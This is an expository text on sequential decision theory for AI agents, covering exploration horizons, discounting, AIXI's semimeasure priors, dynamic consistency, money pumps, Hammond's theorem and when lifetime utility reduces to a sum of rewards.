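Planning a whole life in advance has a practical benefit: the agent takes into account what it could learn. Suppose an agent can choose between two options at every step. The known option always pays 0.9. The unknown option pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. If the agent lives for ten steps and does not discount, three of its policies have these returns:

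| Policy | Unknown option pays 1 | Unknown option pays 0 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the known option | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always take the unknown option | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Try the unknown option once, and keep it only if it pays | 10 | 8.1 | 9.05 |

Trying the unknown option first is the best policy, even though its expected reward on that step is only 0.5. Over T steps, this policy has an expected return of

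0.5 × T + 0.5 × 0.9(T − 1) = 0.95T − 0.45,

while the known option brings 0.9T. Trying it therefore pays only if T is greater than 9. The first step costs the agent 0.4 on average. In return, the agent has an even chance of gaining an extra 0.1 on each remaining step, so it needs more than eight further steps to come out ahead.

The agent explores because some of the policies it compares use what the first step reveals, so it needs no curiosity or separate reward for learning. Its prior determines how long it must live for exploring to be worthwhile. If it gave the unknown option only a 1% chance of giving a reward, it would need to live for more than 891 steps.

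An agent that looks only five steps ahead never tries the unknown option. It expects 0.95 × 5 − 0.45 = 4.3 from trying it and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the known option, so it takes the known one. It learns nothing about the unknown option by doing this, so it makes the same comparison and choice at every step. Over 1,000 steps it earns 900, while an agent that plans for all 1,000 can expect 949.55.

Sunehag and Hutter describe a real case of this problem. MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation to AIXI, plays games such as Pac-Man. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards matter for roughly 100,000 steps. Simulating that many steps before each move would be infeasible, so the program looks ahead only to the end of the current game. That would be ideal if it knew how the game worked. When it doesn't, always doing what seems best for the current game may leave it with a bad policy for the next thousand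 games, so its developers added random moves to make it explore.

### Lives without a known end

Many agents have no fixed last step. For them, discounting bounded rewards keeps the return finite, so it can still serve as the prize in a bet. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first hundred steps adds less than 0.0003 to the return. In the example with two options, an agent that lives forever should try the unknown one if γ is greater than 8/9. Heavier discounting makes the unknown option less worth trying, as a shorter life does.

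Discounting can also represent the risk of dying. If an agent always receives its first reward and then survives each step with probability 0.9, it has a 0.9 chance of receiving the second reward, a 0.81 chance of receiving the third, and so on. Its expected total reward without discounting therefore equals the return of an immortal agent with γ = 0.9.

Pitis adds an axiom called horizon continuity instead of assuming a particular discount factor. If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches permanently to any other, the utility of this combination must approach the utility of following the first policy forever as n grows. What happens in the very distant future can therefore hardly affect utility.

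The axiom excludes some goals that seem reasonable, such as caring only about long-run average reward, because the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect that average. If the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 0, following the first and then switching to the second averages 0, however late the switch comes.

The rule in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* compares two policies over their first n steps, for every n. It counts one policy as at least as good as the other if it does at least as well over the first n steps for all n from some point on. Earning 2 per step then beats earning 1 per step, without any discounting. More generally, a policy with a higher average reward always wins. The rule also separates some policies with the same average. Earning 5 on the first step and 1 on each later step is better than earning 1 on every step, because its total stays 4 ahead.

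However, the rule can leave two policies unranked. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 2, 0, 0, 2 in a repeating cycle. The second policy's total is ahead by 1 after one step, level after two, behind by 1 after three, and level again after four. This pattern repeats, so neither policy stays ahead. Completeness can therefore fail for infinite lives even if the agent can rank all finite histories.

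There may also be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Without discounting, the agent always does better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the best policy is to collect at the fourth step.

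Wyeth and Hutter therefore require utility to be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The waiting agent's utility is not continuous, since a history that begins with a million waits may be worth almost 1 or nothing. They show that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, which lets them define a version of AIXI whose goal does not have to be a sum of rewards.

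### Hypotheses that predict only the start of a history

AIXI is also uncertain about how long its life will last. Some of the programs in its prior predict a few observations and then run forever without producing another. AIXI can't exclude them, because no algorithm can identify all the programs that will stop predicting. The probabilities such a program gives to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give each of two observations a probability of 1/4 and leave the other 1/2 unassigned. An assignment like this is called a semimeasure, and the missing probability is the semimeasure loss.

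One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. The history then ends, and the agent keeps the rewards it has collected so far. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of

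1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

while always taking action 2 has a value of

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3.

The agent should take action 1, the safer action, but this depends on where zero lies on the scale of rewards. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, always taking action 1 is worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent should choose the action more likely to kill it. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the choices of an agent with a fixed lifespan, but it can reverse those of an agent that may die.

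Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They propose that interpreting it as ignorance is just as natural. On this reading, the program has stopped predicting, but the agent's life may continue, and the agent has no idea how. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

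To evaluate a policy under this interpretation, they use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even if the probabilities don't add up to 1. For utilities that are never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to histories with a utility of at least b. The formula adds up these guaranteed probabilities over every level of utility b. For an ordinary probability distribution, the result is the expected utility. For the semimeasures in AIXI's prior, it is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open.

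Suppose only two histories are possible, with utilities of 10 and 4, and a hypothesis gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Both histories have a utility of at least 4, so the semimeasure assigns probability 1 to a utility of at least 4 and probability 0.6 to a utility above 4. The Choquet integral is therefore 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6, which is the same as giving the missing 0.2 to the worse history. If the missing 0.2 is instead a chance of death, and death has a utility of 0, the expected utility is 6.8. A third method is to scale up the known probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 8.5.

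The interpretation can change what the agent does. In the perilous environment, the lowest possible reward is 1, so an ignorant agent assumes that it will get at least 1 at every step after its hypothesis stops making predictions. This raises the value of always taking action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe action. If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 at every step, which, like death, adds nothing.

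The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. Under fairly general conditions, a program can produce better and better estimates of its value from below, whereas this can fail under the death interpretation if some rewards are negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. An agent that knows nothing about the rest of its life could just as reasonably assume something better than the worst.

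The pessimistic agent's choices also fit ordinary expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals an expected utility in which the missing probability is a chance of death, and death is exactly as bad as the worst life that could have followed. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore could not tell whether it expects to die or has no idea what comes next.

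## Will the agent keep to the plan it chose at the start?

An agent can choose a whole policy at the start, or it can choose each action when the time comes. The results may differ, because an option can seem better when it is immediately available than it did in advance. Someone who decides in the morning to skip dessert may still order one in the evening. If an agent changes its mind like this, we can't reliably predict its actions from the policy it ranked highest at the start.

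### Dynamic consistency and separability

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. Its choices are separable if, at each point, they depend only on what can still happen. Past events may affect these choices only as evidence about the future. Events that can no longer happen, which Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) call "unreachable eventualities" in *Are bygones bygones?*, may not affect them. Many economists call separability "consequentialism".

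Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, give the example of a company that starts making a product, learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and then decides how to market it. Suppose that an advertising campaign adds 10 to the company's utility if the market is big and subtracts 4 if it is small, and that the probabilities are:

| | Big market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
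| High cost | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low cost | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At the start, planning to advertise if the cost is high adds 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 to expected utility, and planning to advertise if it is low adds 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. The best plan is therefore to advertise only if the cost is low. Suppose the cost turns out to be high. The probability of a big market is now 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and advertising is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 4 = −0.5, so the company keeps to its plan. As with the bets on two horse races, the new figure (−0.5) is the old one (−0.2) divided by the probability of what the agent has learned (0.4), so its sign stays the same.

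The same holds for any event E that the agent may learn about:

U(plan) = P(E) × U(plan given E) + P(not E) × U(plan given not E)

The instructions for what to do after E affect only U(plan given E). If other instructions made that value higher, a plan containing them would have had a higher total, so the original plan would not have been the best one. A Bayesian agent therefore has no reason to abandon its best plan when E occurs. Its choices are also separable, because U(plan given E) leaves out everything that would have happened without E. Rewards it has already collected make no difference, since they add the same amount to every remaining option.

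This argument requires E to have a positive probability. Otherwise, a plan can contain foolish instructions for E without lowering its value. The agent must also use the same utility function throughout its life.

### Allais's choices in two decision trees

An agent with the Allais pattern can't have both properties. Take the draw from 100 tickets again, but let the agent wait before choosing. If the draw produces one of tickets 1–11, the agent chooses between a sure million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Tickets 12–100 give it no choice. They pay 1 million in what we can call the rich tree and nothing in the poor tree. Each plan then amounts to one of Allais's four options:

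| | Tickets 12–100 pay | Plan to take the sure million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich tree | 1 million | A | B |
| Poor tree | nothing | C | D |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, so it plans to take the million in the rich tree and to gamble in the poor one. When it has to choose, tickets 12–100 have been ruled out, and the same options remain in both trees. If its choices are separable, it must choose the same way in both trees, which breaks its plan in one of them. If it keeps to both plans, its choice depends on what it would have won with a ticket that was not drawn.

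Which plan fails depends on the agent. The agent described earlier, which uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule, values a sure million at 0.5 and the gamble at (10/11)² × 1 ≈ 0.83. If it applies its rule afresh, it gambles in both trees and so breaks its plan in the rich one. An agent that always takes a sure million when offered one breaks its plan in the poor tree instead.

Ellsberg's urn creates a similar conflict, and it can make free information unwelcome. Suppose an agent prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", but will learn whether the ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If not, suppose the agent would rather bet on red than on black. Its choices then amount to betting on "red or yellow", which it now considers the worse bet, so it would prefer not to be told. (If it would rather bet on black, the same conflict arises with the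 simple bets on red and on black.) Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agent always welcomes more information exactly when it satisfies one half of dynamic consistency. That half requires that if the agent would prefer one option to another after learning that an event occurred, and the two options agree whenever the event doesn't occur, then it already has that preference beforehand.

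Hill (2013) replies in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that a plan covers only the situations the agent foresees. An agent that thinks it may learn nothing about the ball before betting has to plan for that case too. Its initial preference may then match what it would do if it learned nothing, so a different choice after hearing "not yellow" need not break any plan. This is a fair point about agents that don't know what they will be told, but it doesn't help one that knows exactly which report is coming. Hill proves that such an agent can't have Ellsberg's preferences to begin with if it is dynamically consistent in Hill's sense.

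### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of conflict into a general argument for expected utility. The argument concerns a rule of behaviour for decision trees, which contain choices, chance events with known probabilities, and points at which the agent learns something about an uncertain state of the world. At every choice, the rule allows one or more of the available actions. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, sets out the premises in a summary that Hammond approved:

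- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every possible finite tree whose branches end in consequences of the given kind.
- Consistency: the rule allows the same actions at a choice whether the rest of the tree stands alone or belongs to a larger tree.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shapes of the trees.

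Hammond's consistency premise includes separability, because it allows only the rest of the tree to affect a choice. His "consequentialism" is a different condition, which makes the order of the choices irrelevant. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* splits the argument into the principles of dynamic consistency, separability and reduction of sequential choice.

The theorem is that behaviour meets the three premises exactly when it maximises complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. If, in addition, small changes in probability never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

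Transitivity follows because a cycle of preferences leads to a contradiction. Suppose a traveller picks Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. When all three are offered at once, the traveller must find at least one acceptable. If that city is Amsterdam, it should still be acceptable when the traveller first chooses between Bangkok and "decide later between Amsterdam and Cardiff", because the same three cities are achievable. But the traveller would pick Cardiff at the later choice, and so can never end up in Amsterdam. A similar contradiction arises if the acceptable city is Bangkok or Cardiff.

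The argument for independence uses a decision tree with a chance event. With probability a, the agent gets to choose between lotteries p and q, and otherwise it gets lottery r. By consistency, it chooses p in the tree exactly when it would choose p over q on their own. Choosing p there amounts to choosing the mixture ap + (1 − a)r over aq + (1 − a)r. By consequentialism, it must make the same choice when offered the two mixtures directly, as independence requires.

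In the theorem, every chance event has a positive probability. At a choice that the agent has no chance of reaching, every action gives the same overall lottery, so comparing lotteries doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* extends the theory by replacing zero probabilities with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The agent then uses events with infinitesimal probability only to break ties. The extension matters mostly in game theory, where a player has to consider moves that nobody is expected to make.

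*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret, using an example from Savage. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and a buyer is inclined to pay the extra because it looks small next to the price of the car. Yet if he already owned the car, he would refuse to pay $93.85 for a radio. Regret here means having made a foreseeable mistake, not having bad luck or feeling disappointed. Hammond proves that an agent's preferences can support behaviour that avoids such mistakes in every finite decision tree exactly when they are complete, transitive, and satisfy both independence and a strict sure-thing principle, under which the agent treats no event as impossible. The test doesn't require continuity, so preferences that put one goal absolutely ahead of another also pass.

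In this version, the agent may revise its plan at every step, and only its actual behaviour counts. The argument relies mostly on consequentialism. In the rich tree, the agent with Buchak's rule ends up with B even though A was achievable and it ranked A higher at the start. Hammond would call that outcome predictably regrettable. But the theorem gives grounds for criticising only consequences that the agent could foresee, and Hammond leaves trees that gain unexpected branches for later work.

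### Why a consistent agent updates by Bayes' rule

Savage's postulates, like Sunehag and Hutter's axioms, leave open whether an agent will act on its conditional preferences once it has learned something. Dynamic consistency requires that it does. Before the two horse races, the agent described earlier plans to accept a bet that pays 1 if C wins and loses 2 if D wins, provided that A has won. If it then gives C a probability of 0.5 after A's victory, instead of the 0.75 that Bayes' rule requires, the bet is worth −0.5, so the agent turns it down and breaks its plan. Epstein and Schneider (2003) describe it as well known that an agent whose preferences always fit expected utility is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates its prior by Bayes' rule.

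Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that dynamic consistency strongly constrains an agent even without the sure-thing principle. If a dynamically consistent agent satisfies Savage's other axioms, its updating must be Bayesian, as *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang, 2003) reports. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agent must also rank options only by the probabilities they give to each consequence. Such an agent can show Allais's pattern of choices but not Ellsberg's, which no single set of probabilities fits.

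Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived both expected utility and Bayesian updating from axioms about an agent's preferences before and after it learns something. Dynamic consistency and separability replace the sure-thing principle, which they together imply. Suppose an agent betting on a horse race prefers bet f to bet g, and the two pay the same if horse C wins. By dynamic consistency, it still prefers f after learning that C has lost. Let f′ and g′ be the same bets with a different shared payment if C wins. By separability, the agent prefers f′ to g′ after learning that C has lost, because the payment for C no longer matters. By dynamic consistency, it must then also prefer f′ to g′ before the race, as the sure-thing principle requires.

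Small departures from Bayes' rule may do little harm. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, studies someone who replaces their model of the world when it fails a statistical test. In that setting, a person is dynamically consistent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them, and someone who rarely switches models is vulnerable only to small Dutch books.

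### A money pump and two ways out

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent with Buchak's rule makes such a series of trades in the rich tree. Suppose the prizes are in dollars and the agent's utility rises in a straight line between $0 and $1 million, with each $1,000 adding 0.0005. The agent starts with option B.

1. Before the draw, a trader offers to exchange B for A for a fee of $1,000. A is worth 0.5 − 0.0005 = 0.4995 after the fee, and B is worth 0.495, so the agent accepts.
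2. If the draw produces one of tickets 1–11, the trader offers to exchange the sure million for the gamble, for another $1,000. The gamble is worth about 0.83 and the million about 0.5, so the agent accepts again.

The agent receives $2,000 less than B would have paid on tickets 1–11 and $1,000 less on tickets 12–100, so it loses money on every ticket.

This pump works because the agent is naive. It pays for A without foreseeing that it will later exchange the sure million for the gamble. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices, starting from the last, and plans around them. It sees that if it bought A, it would end up with B at a higher price, so it refuses the first trade.

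However, foresight doesn't fully protect the agent. Suppose somebody offers to take $1,000 to remove the option of gambling. The sophisticated agent accepts, because it prefers A at 0.4995 to the B it would otherwise end up with. Yet it could have had A for free by taking the sure million when the time came. In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this counts as a money pump on the usual definition.

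A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would choose differently on reconsidering. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The resolute agent takes the sure million in the rich tree and gambles in the poor one. In the pump above, it pays $1,000 to exchange B for A, which it prefers even at that price, then refuses the second trade and keeps A. It has no reason to pay anyone to remove the option of gambling. In Hammond's terms, it rejects the consistency premise, because its choice depends on the larger tree. The sophisticated agent instead rejects consequentialism, because it chooses A when offered A and B directly but ends up with B in the rich tree.

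Thornley cites the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute agents. If the agent would now rather gamble, taking the million goes against its preferences. If it has changed its preferences to suit the plan, it is no longer defending the ones it started with. The economist Mark Machina suggested an answer in 1989, when he argued for giving up separability. In his example, a mother can give a single treat to one of her two children and prefers to toss a coin for it. When the first child wins, the second asks for another toss. The mother refuses without going against her preferences, because she cares that both children had a chance.

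Machina's answer works for agents that care about past risks. But such an agent's outcomes arguably include how it reached them, so "the first child gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the first child gets the treat". If outcomes are described that way, the mother can satisfy independence. The dilemma remains for an agent that cares only about money and would rather gamble once it holds one of tickets 1–11.

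Sarin and Wakker require an agent to satisfy both properties only in the tree it actually faces. They also require it to use the same kind of rule for whole plans and single steps. Under these requirements, rules such as Buchak's can depart from expected utility at only one stage of the tree, while rules based on sets of priors are less restricted.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether people give up dynamic consistency or separability. Their 157 participants bet on the colour of a card from a bag of 200, of which 66 were red and the rest were blue and yellow in an unknown proportion. The mix of colours was the same among odd-numbered and even-numbered cards, so a bet on blue if the card was odd and yellow if it was even had a known 67 in 200 chance of winning, slightly better than a bet on red. Once participants learned that the card was odd, for example, the chance of blue was unknown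 again, and they could switch to red. About a third of the participants disliked unknown chances. Most of these gave up dynamic consistency and kept separability, and violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of separability. This suggests that few people are naturally resolute, though a designer could still build a machine that is.

### Choosing a policy without reconsidering it

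*On The Independence Axiom* uses resolute choice to defend ergodicity economics, a research programme that judges a series of bets by the long-run growth rate of the bettor's wealth. The essay concludes that a resolute agent can safely violate independence because it picks a strategy for its whole life and keeps to it. One commenter objected that agents that obey independence also keep to their plans. To support its conclusion, the essay would need a case in which the agent's strategy differs from what it would choose on reconsidering. Another commenter doubted that the agent violates independence at all, since it appears to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. The author replied that it does so when gains multiply wealth but not when they add to it.

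The debate also covers agents that choose a policy from the standpoint they had before observing anything. The essay quotes Scott Garrabrant, who objects that all known arguments for expected utility assume that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. An agent that keeps caring about those worlds is called updateless. Benja Fallenstein had earlier argued that an ideal adviser, choosing once between giant tables that list an action for every situation, should obey independence as long as each outcome's description includes everything that matters.

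An agent that chooses such a table and then only looks up its actions never reconsiders, so the pump described above can't exploit it, even if it violates independence. The case for independence must then rest on how the agent should rank the tables, as it does in Fallenstein's argument. Sunehag and Hutter also treat a whole policy as one choice, so they can't use the threat of broken plans to justify their convexity axiom and have to defend it directly.

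### Can a money pump justify completeness?

The traveller from the earlier example can't compare Bangkok with either a 70% or a 71% chance of Cardiff (and otherwise Amsterdam). The traveller holds the 71% ticket, exchanges it for Bangkok, and then exchanges Bangkok for the 70% ticket. Neither exchange goes against a preference, yet the traveller ends up with a ticket that is clearly worse than the original.

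Gustafsson uses cases like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. This pump is weaker than the one above because the traveller is permitted to make these exchanges but has no reason to. The argument therefore relies on separability, which says that if exchanging Bangkok for the 70% ticket is acceptable on its own, it must remain acceptable whatever the traveller gave up earlier. Thornley rejects that step. The traveller can adopt a rule never to choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. If they have given up the 71% ticket, they then keep Bangkok rather than exchange it for the 70% ticket.

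Thornley's reply seems strong, because Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute agents is a weak objection here. The traveller has no preference between Bangkok and the 70% ticket, so keeping Bangkok doesn't require acting against a preference or changing one. However, the traveller must remember which options they have turned down, which could be a long list after a lifetime of choices.

Hammond's theorem also implies completeness, but largely because it assumes that the rule always allows at least one action. If the rule allows either of two options, they count as equally good. In the discussion of Grilo's summary, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this concerns only how we can describe an agent's behaviour, and doesn't show that an agent should have complete preferences while it is still deciding. Grilo agrees, and adds that an agent that found the two options incomparable and picked one arbitrarily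 would behave in the same way.

That is true for a single pair of options, but not for the traveller's three. A traveller who picks arbitrarily would accept either Bangkok or the 71% ticket, and either Bangkok or the 70% ticket, but would never take the 70% ticket when the 71% one was available. If Bangkok were exactly as good as each ticket, the two tickets would be equally good. The traveller's behaviour therefore violates Hammond's premises. To satisfy them, the traveller would have to act as if Bangkok had a definite place on the scale, whatever they thought privately.

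### Reversals caused by discounting

Plans can also fail when nothing is uncertain. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, recounts that researchers first studied inconsistent choice in settings without risk, where preferences change over time. Discounting can cause such changes. Suppose an agent multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + delay), where the delay is the number of steps until the reward arrives. It can have a reward of 10, or 15 one step later. The table compares this agent with one that discounts geometrically, multiplying each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay:

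| Discounting | When the 10 arrives | Value of 10 | Value of 15, one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + delay) | now | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1/(1 + delay) | in five steps | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | now | 10 | 13.5 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | in five steps | 5.90 | 7.97 |

Five steps before the reward of 10 becomes available, the first agent plans to wait for the 15, but when the time comes it takes the 10. It has learned nothing new, and its discounting rule hasn't changed. It switches because an extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight more when the reward is near. Going from no delay to one step halves the weight, while going from five steps to six reduces it only from 1/6 to 1/7.

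If this agent is sophisticated, it will give up 1 to bind itself to its plan, a commitment that a resolute agent doesn't need. Five steps ahead, a guaranteed 14 in place of the 15 is worth 14/7 = 2, which is more than the 1.67 it expects from giving in.

With geometric discounting, each extra step of delay multiplies both values by γ, so their order never changes. An agent always waits for the 15 if its γ is above 2/3 and always takes the 10 if its γ is below 2/3. No other way of weighting rewards by their delay keeps the order fixed for every pair of rewards, because that requires each extra step to reduce the weight by the same proportion, as geometric discounting does.

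An agent can still use the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on consistently if it attaches them to fixed steps, counted from the start of its life. When step 5 arrives, the reward at that step still has weight 1/6 and the reward at step 6 still has weight 1/7, so the agent waits for the 15 as planned. The reversal happens only if the agent restarts the count at every step.

A program that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead restarts the count in this way. If it adds up only the next five rewards, it gives them weights of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Offered a choice between 1 as its fifth reward and 2 as its sixth, it plans to take the 1, because the sixth reward has weight 0. One step later both rewards have weight 1, so it changes its plan to take the 2.

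## When can lifetime utility be written as a sum of rewards?

The discounting examples took the rewards as given, but rewards don't appear in the axioms of rational preference. For a long-lived agent, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility for each whole history. Reinforcement learning instead assumes a reward for each step and adds the rewards up.

Rewards are a much more compact description. If four different steps are possible at any time, there are 4¹⁰ histories of ten steps, or about a million, and the theorem lets each have a utility unrelated to the others. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires just four numbers and a discount factor. (Here a step is one observation together with one action, and a history is a sequence of steps. It contains no rewards, because the rewards are what we are trying to find.)

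We can turn any utility function into a sum of rewards if the rewards may depend on the past. Let the reward for step t after history h be the resulting change in utility:

reward(t after h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them may require remembering the entire past. It is harder to determine which preferences a Markov reward can express.

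### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues point out that if both Sutton and McCarthy are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

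Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what it means to express a goal. Suppose the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that a reward of 1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other expresses this goal. But the designer must already know the policy to write down these rewards, which leaves the agent very little to work out. The theorems that follow set a higher standard by requiring the rewards to rank all the options, good and bad, in the same order as the preferences do.

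### A discount factor that depends on state and action

Pitis gives an example of preferences that no fixed discount factor can fit. An agent walks forever along the side of a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. It assigns these utilities to some of its possible lives:

| Life | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
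| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Start high and jump down twice | 70 |
| Start high, stay for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| Start in the middle and jump down | 80 |
| Start in the middle, stay for one step, then jump down | 70 |

Suppose each kind of step has its own reward and the discount factor is always γ. Waiting for one step on the high path changes a life worth 70 into one worth 60, so the reward for staying high must be 60 − 70γ. Similarly, the reward for staying in the middle must be 70 − 80γ. An agent that stays on one path forever gets the same reward at every step, so its return is

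(60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) on the high path, and

(70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) on the middle path.

The first is 10 less than the second for any value of γ. With γ = 0.9, for example, they are −30 and −20. Yet the agent values staying high 50 more than staying in the middle.

These utilities satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms, though they may look odd. Four of the axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Two others, both introduced earlier, are horizon continuity and indifference between policies that generate the same course of events. The last is dynamic consistency, which here means that the agent ranks policies for the rest of its life in the same order just before and just after taking an action.

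Dynamic consistency produces the rewards. Suppose the agent is about to take action a in state s. It ranks the policies it could follow afterwards by expected utility, and it will rank them by expected utility again once it has acted. The two rankings are the same, so the two utility functions differ only by a positive factor and a constant, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. The constant serves as the reward and the factor as the discount:

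V(s, a then π) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × V(next state, π)

On the cliff, staying high can have a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, while staying in the middle can have a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875. Staying high forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying high for one step before jumping twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. Both results match the values in the table.

A fixed discount factor would be enough for an agent that always finds the best policy. Pitis proves that, for any fixed γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, some reward function makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives it the right value in every state. In the cliff example, jumping down is optimal in both versions. The versions differ on inferior policies, which matters because an agent that is still learning, or that can't find the best policy, has to choose among those.

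### Memoryless and additive preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar formula by adding only memorylessness to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite histories, and, as in the later work on lexicographic utility, a shared past doesn't change its ranking of two futures. By the same reasoning as before, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

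u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where the multiplier m(t) is a positive number. It takes the place of the matrix Γ(e) in the lexicographic version.

Lifetime utility is a plain sum of rewards only if every multiplier is 1. Suppose a robot can work carefully, for a reward of 1, or carelessly, for a reward of 2, but careless work halves the value of everything after it. If the rest of its life is worth 10 before any halving, working carefully gives a total of 11 and working carelessly gives 7. If the rest is worth only 1, the totals are 2 and 2.5, so working carelessly is better. The robot's preferences are memoryless, because halving the value of every future doesn't change how those futures rank, but it can't choose its first step without knowing how good the rest of its life will be.

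Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such cases with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose two lotteries each have a branch with the same probability, and those branches start with the same events but continue differently. Additivity requires that the ranking of the lotteries stay the same if we replace those starting events with the same new events in both branches, even if the lotteries' other branches differ.

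The proof that this makes the multiplier 1 takes two lines. An even chance of h or the empty history is exactly as good as an even chance of the empty history or h, since these are the same lottery. By additivity, we can put t in front of h on one side and in front of the empty history on the other:

½(t followed by h) + ½(empty) ~ ½(t) + ½(h)

The empty history has utility 0, so u(t followed by h) = r(t) + u(h). Each part of a life then adds the same amount whatever comes before or after it.

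Even an ordinary discount factor below 1 violates additivity, because the first step reduces the value of all later ones. But a designer can get the same effect as discounting by building in a constant risk of death, as we saw earlier.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over histories of observations and actions, and they don't assume that the agent can see the state of its environment. They add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, called temporal γ-indifference. It states that putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. One can express this without mentioning utilities, by using lotteries. For all A and B, which may be histories or lotteries over them, the agent must be indifferent between

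- (t followed by A) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- (t followed by B) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

This is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets a wonderful life or a dull one, and one of the two lives begins with an extra hour in a waiting room. The agent has a 1/2 chance of waiting whichever life the hour delays, and the axiom requires it to be indifferent between the two options. When γ(t) is below 1, delay reduces the value of what follows, so the coin has to be weighted to compensate.

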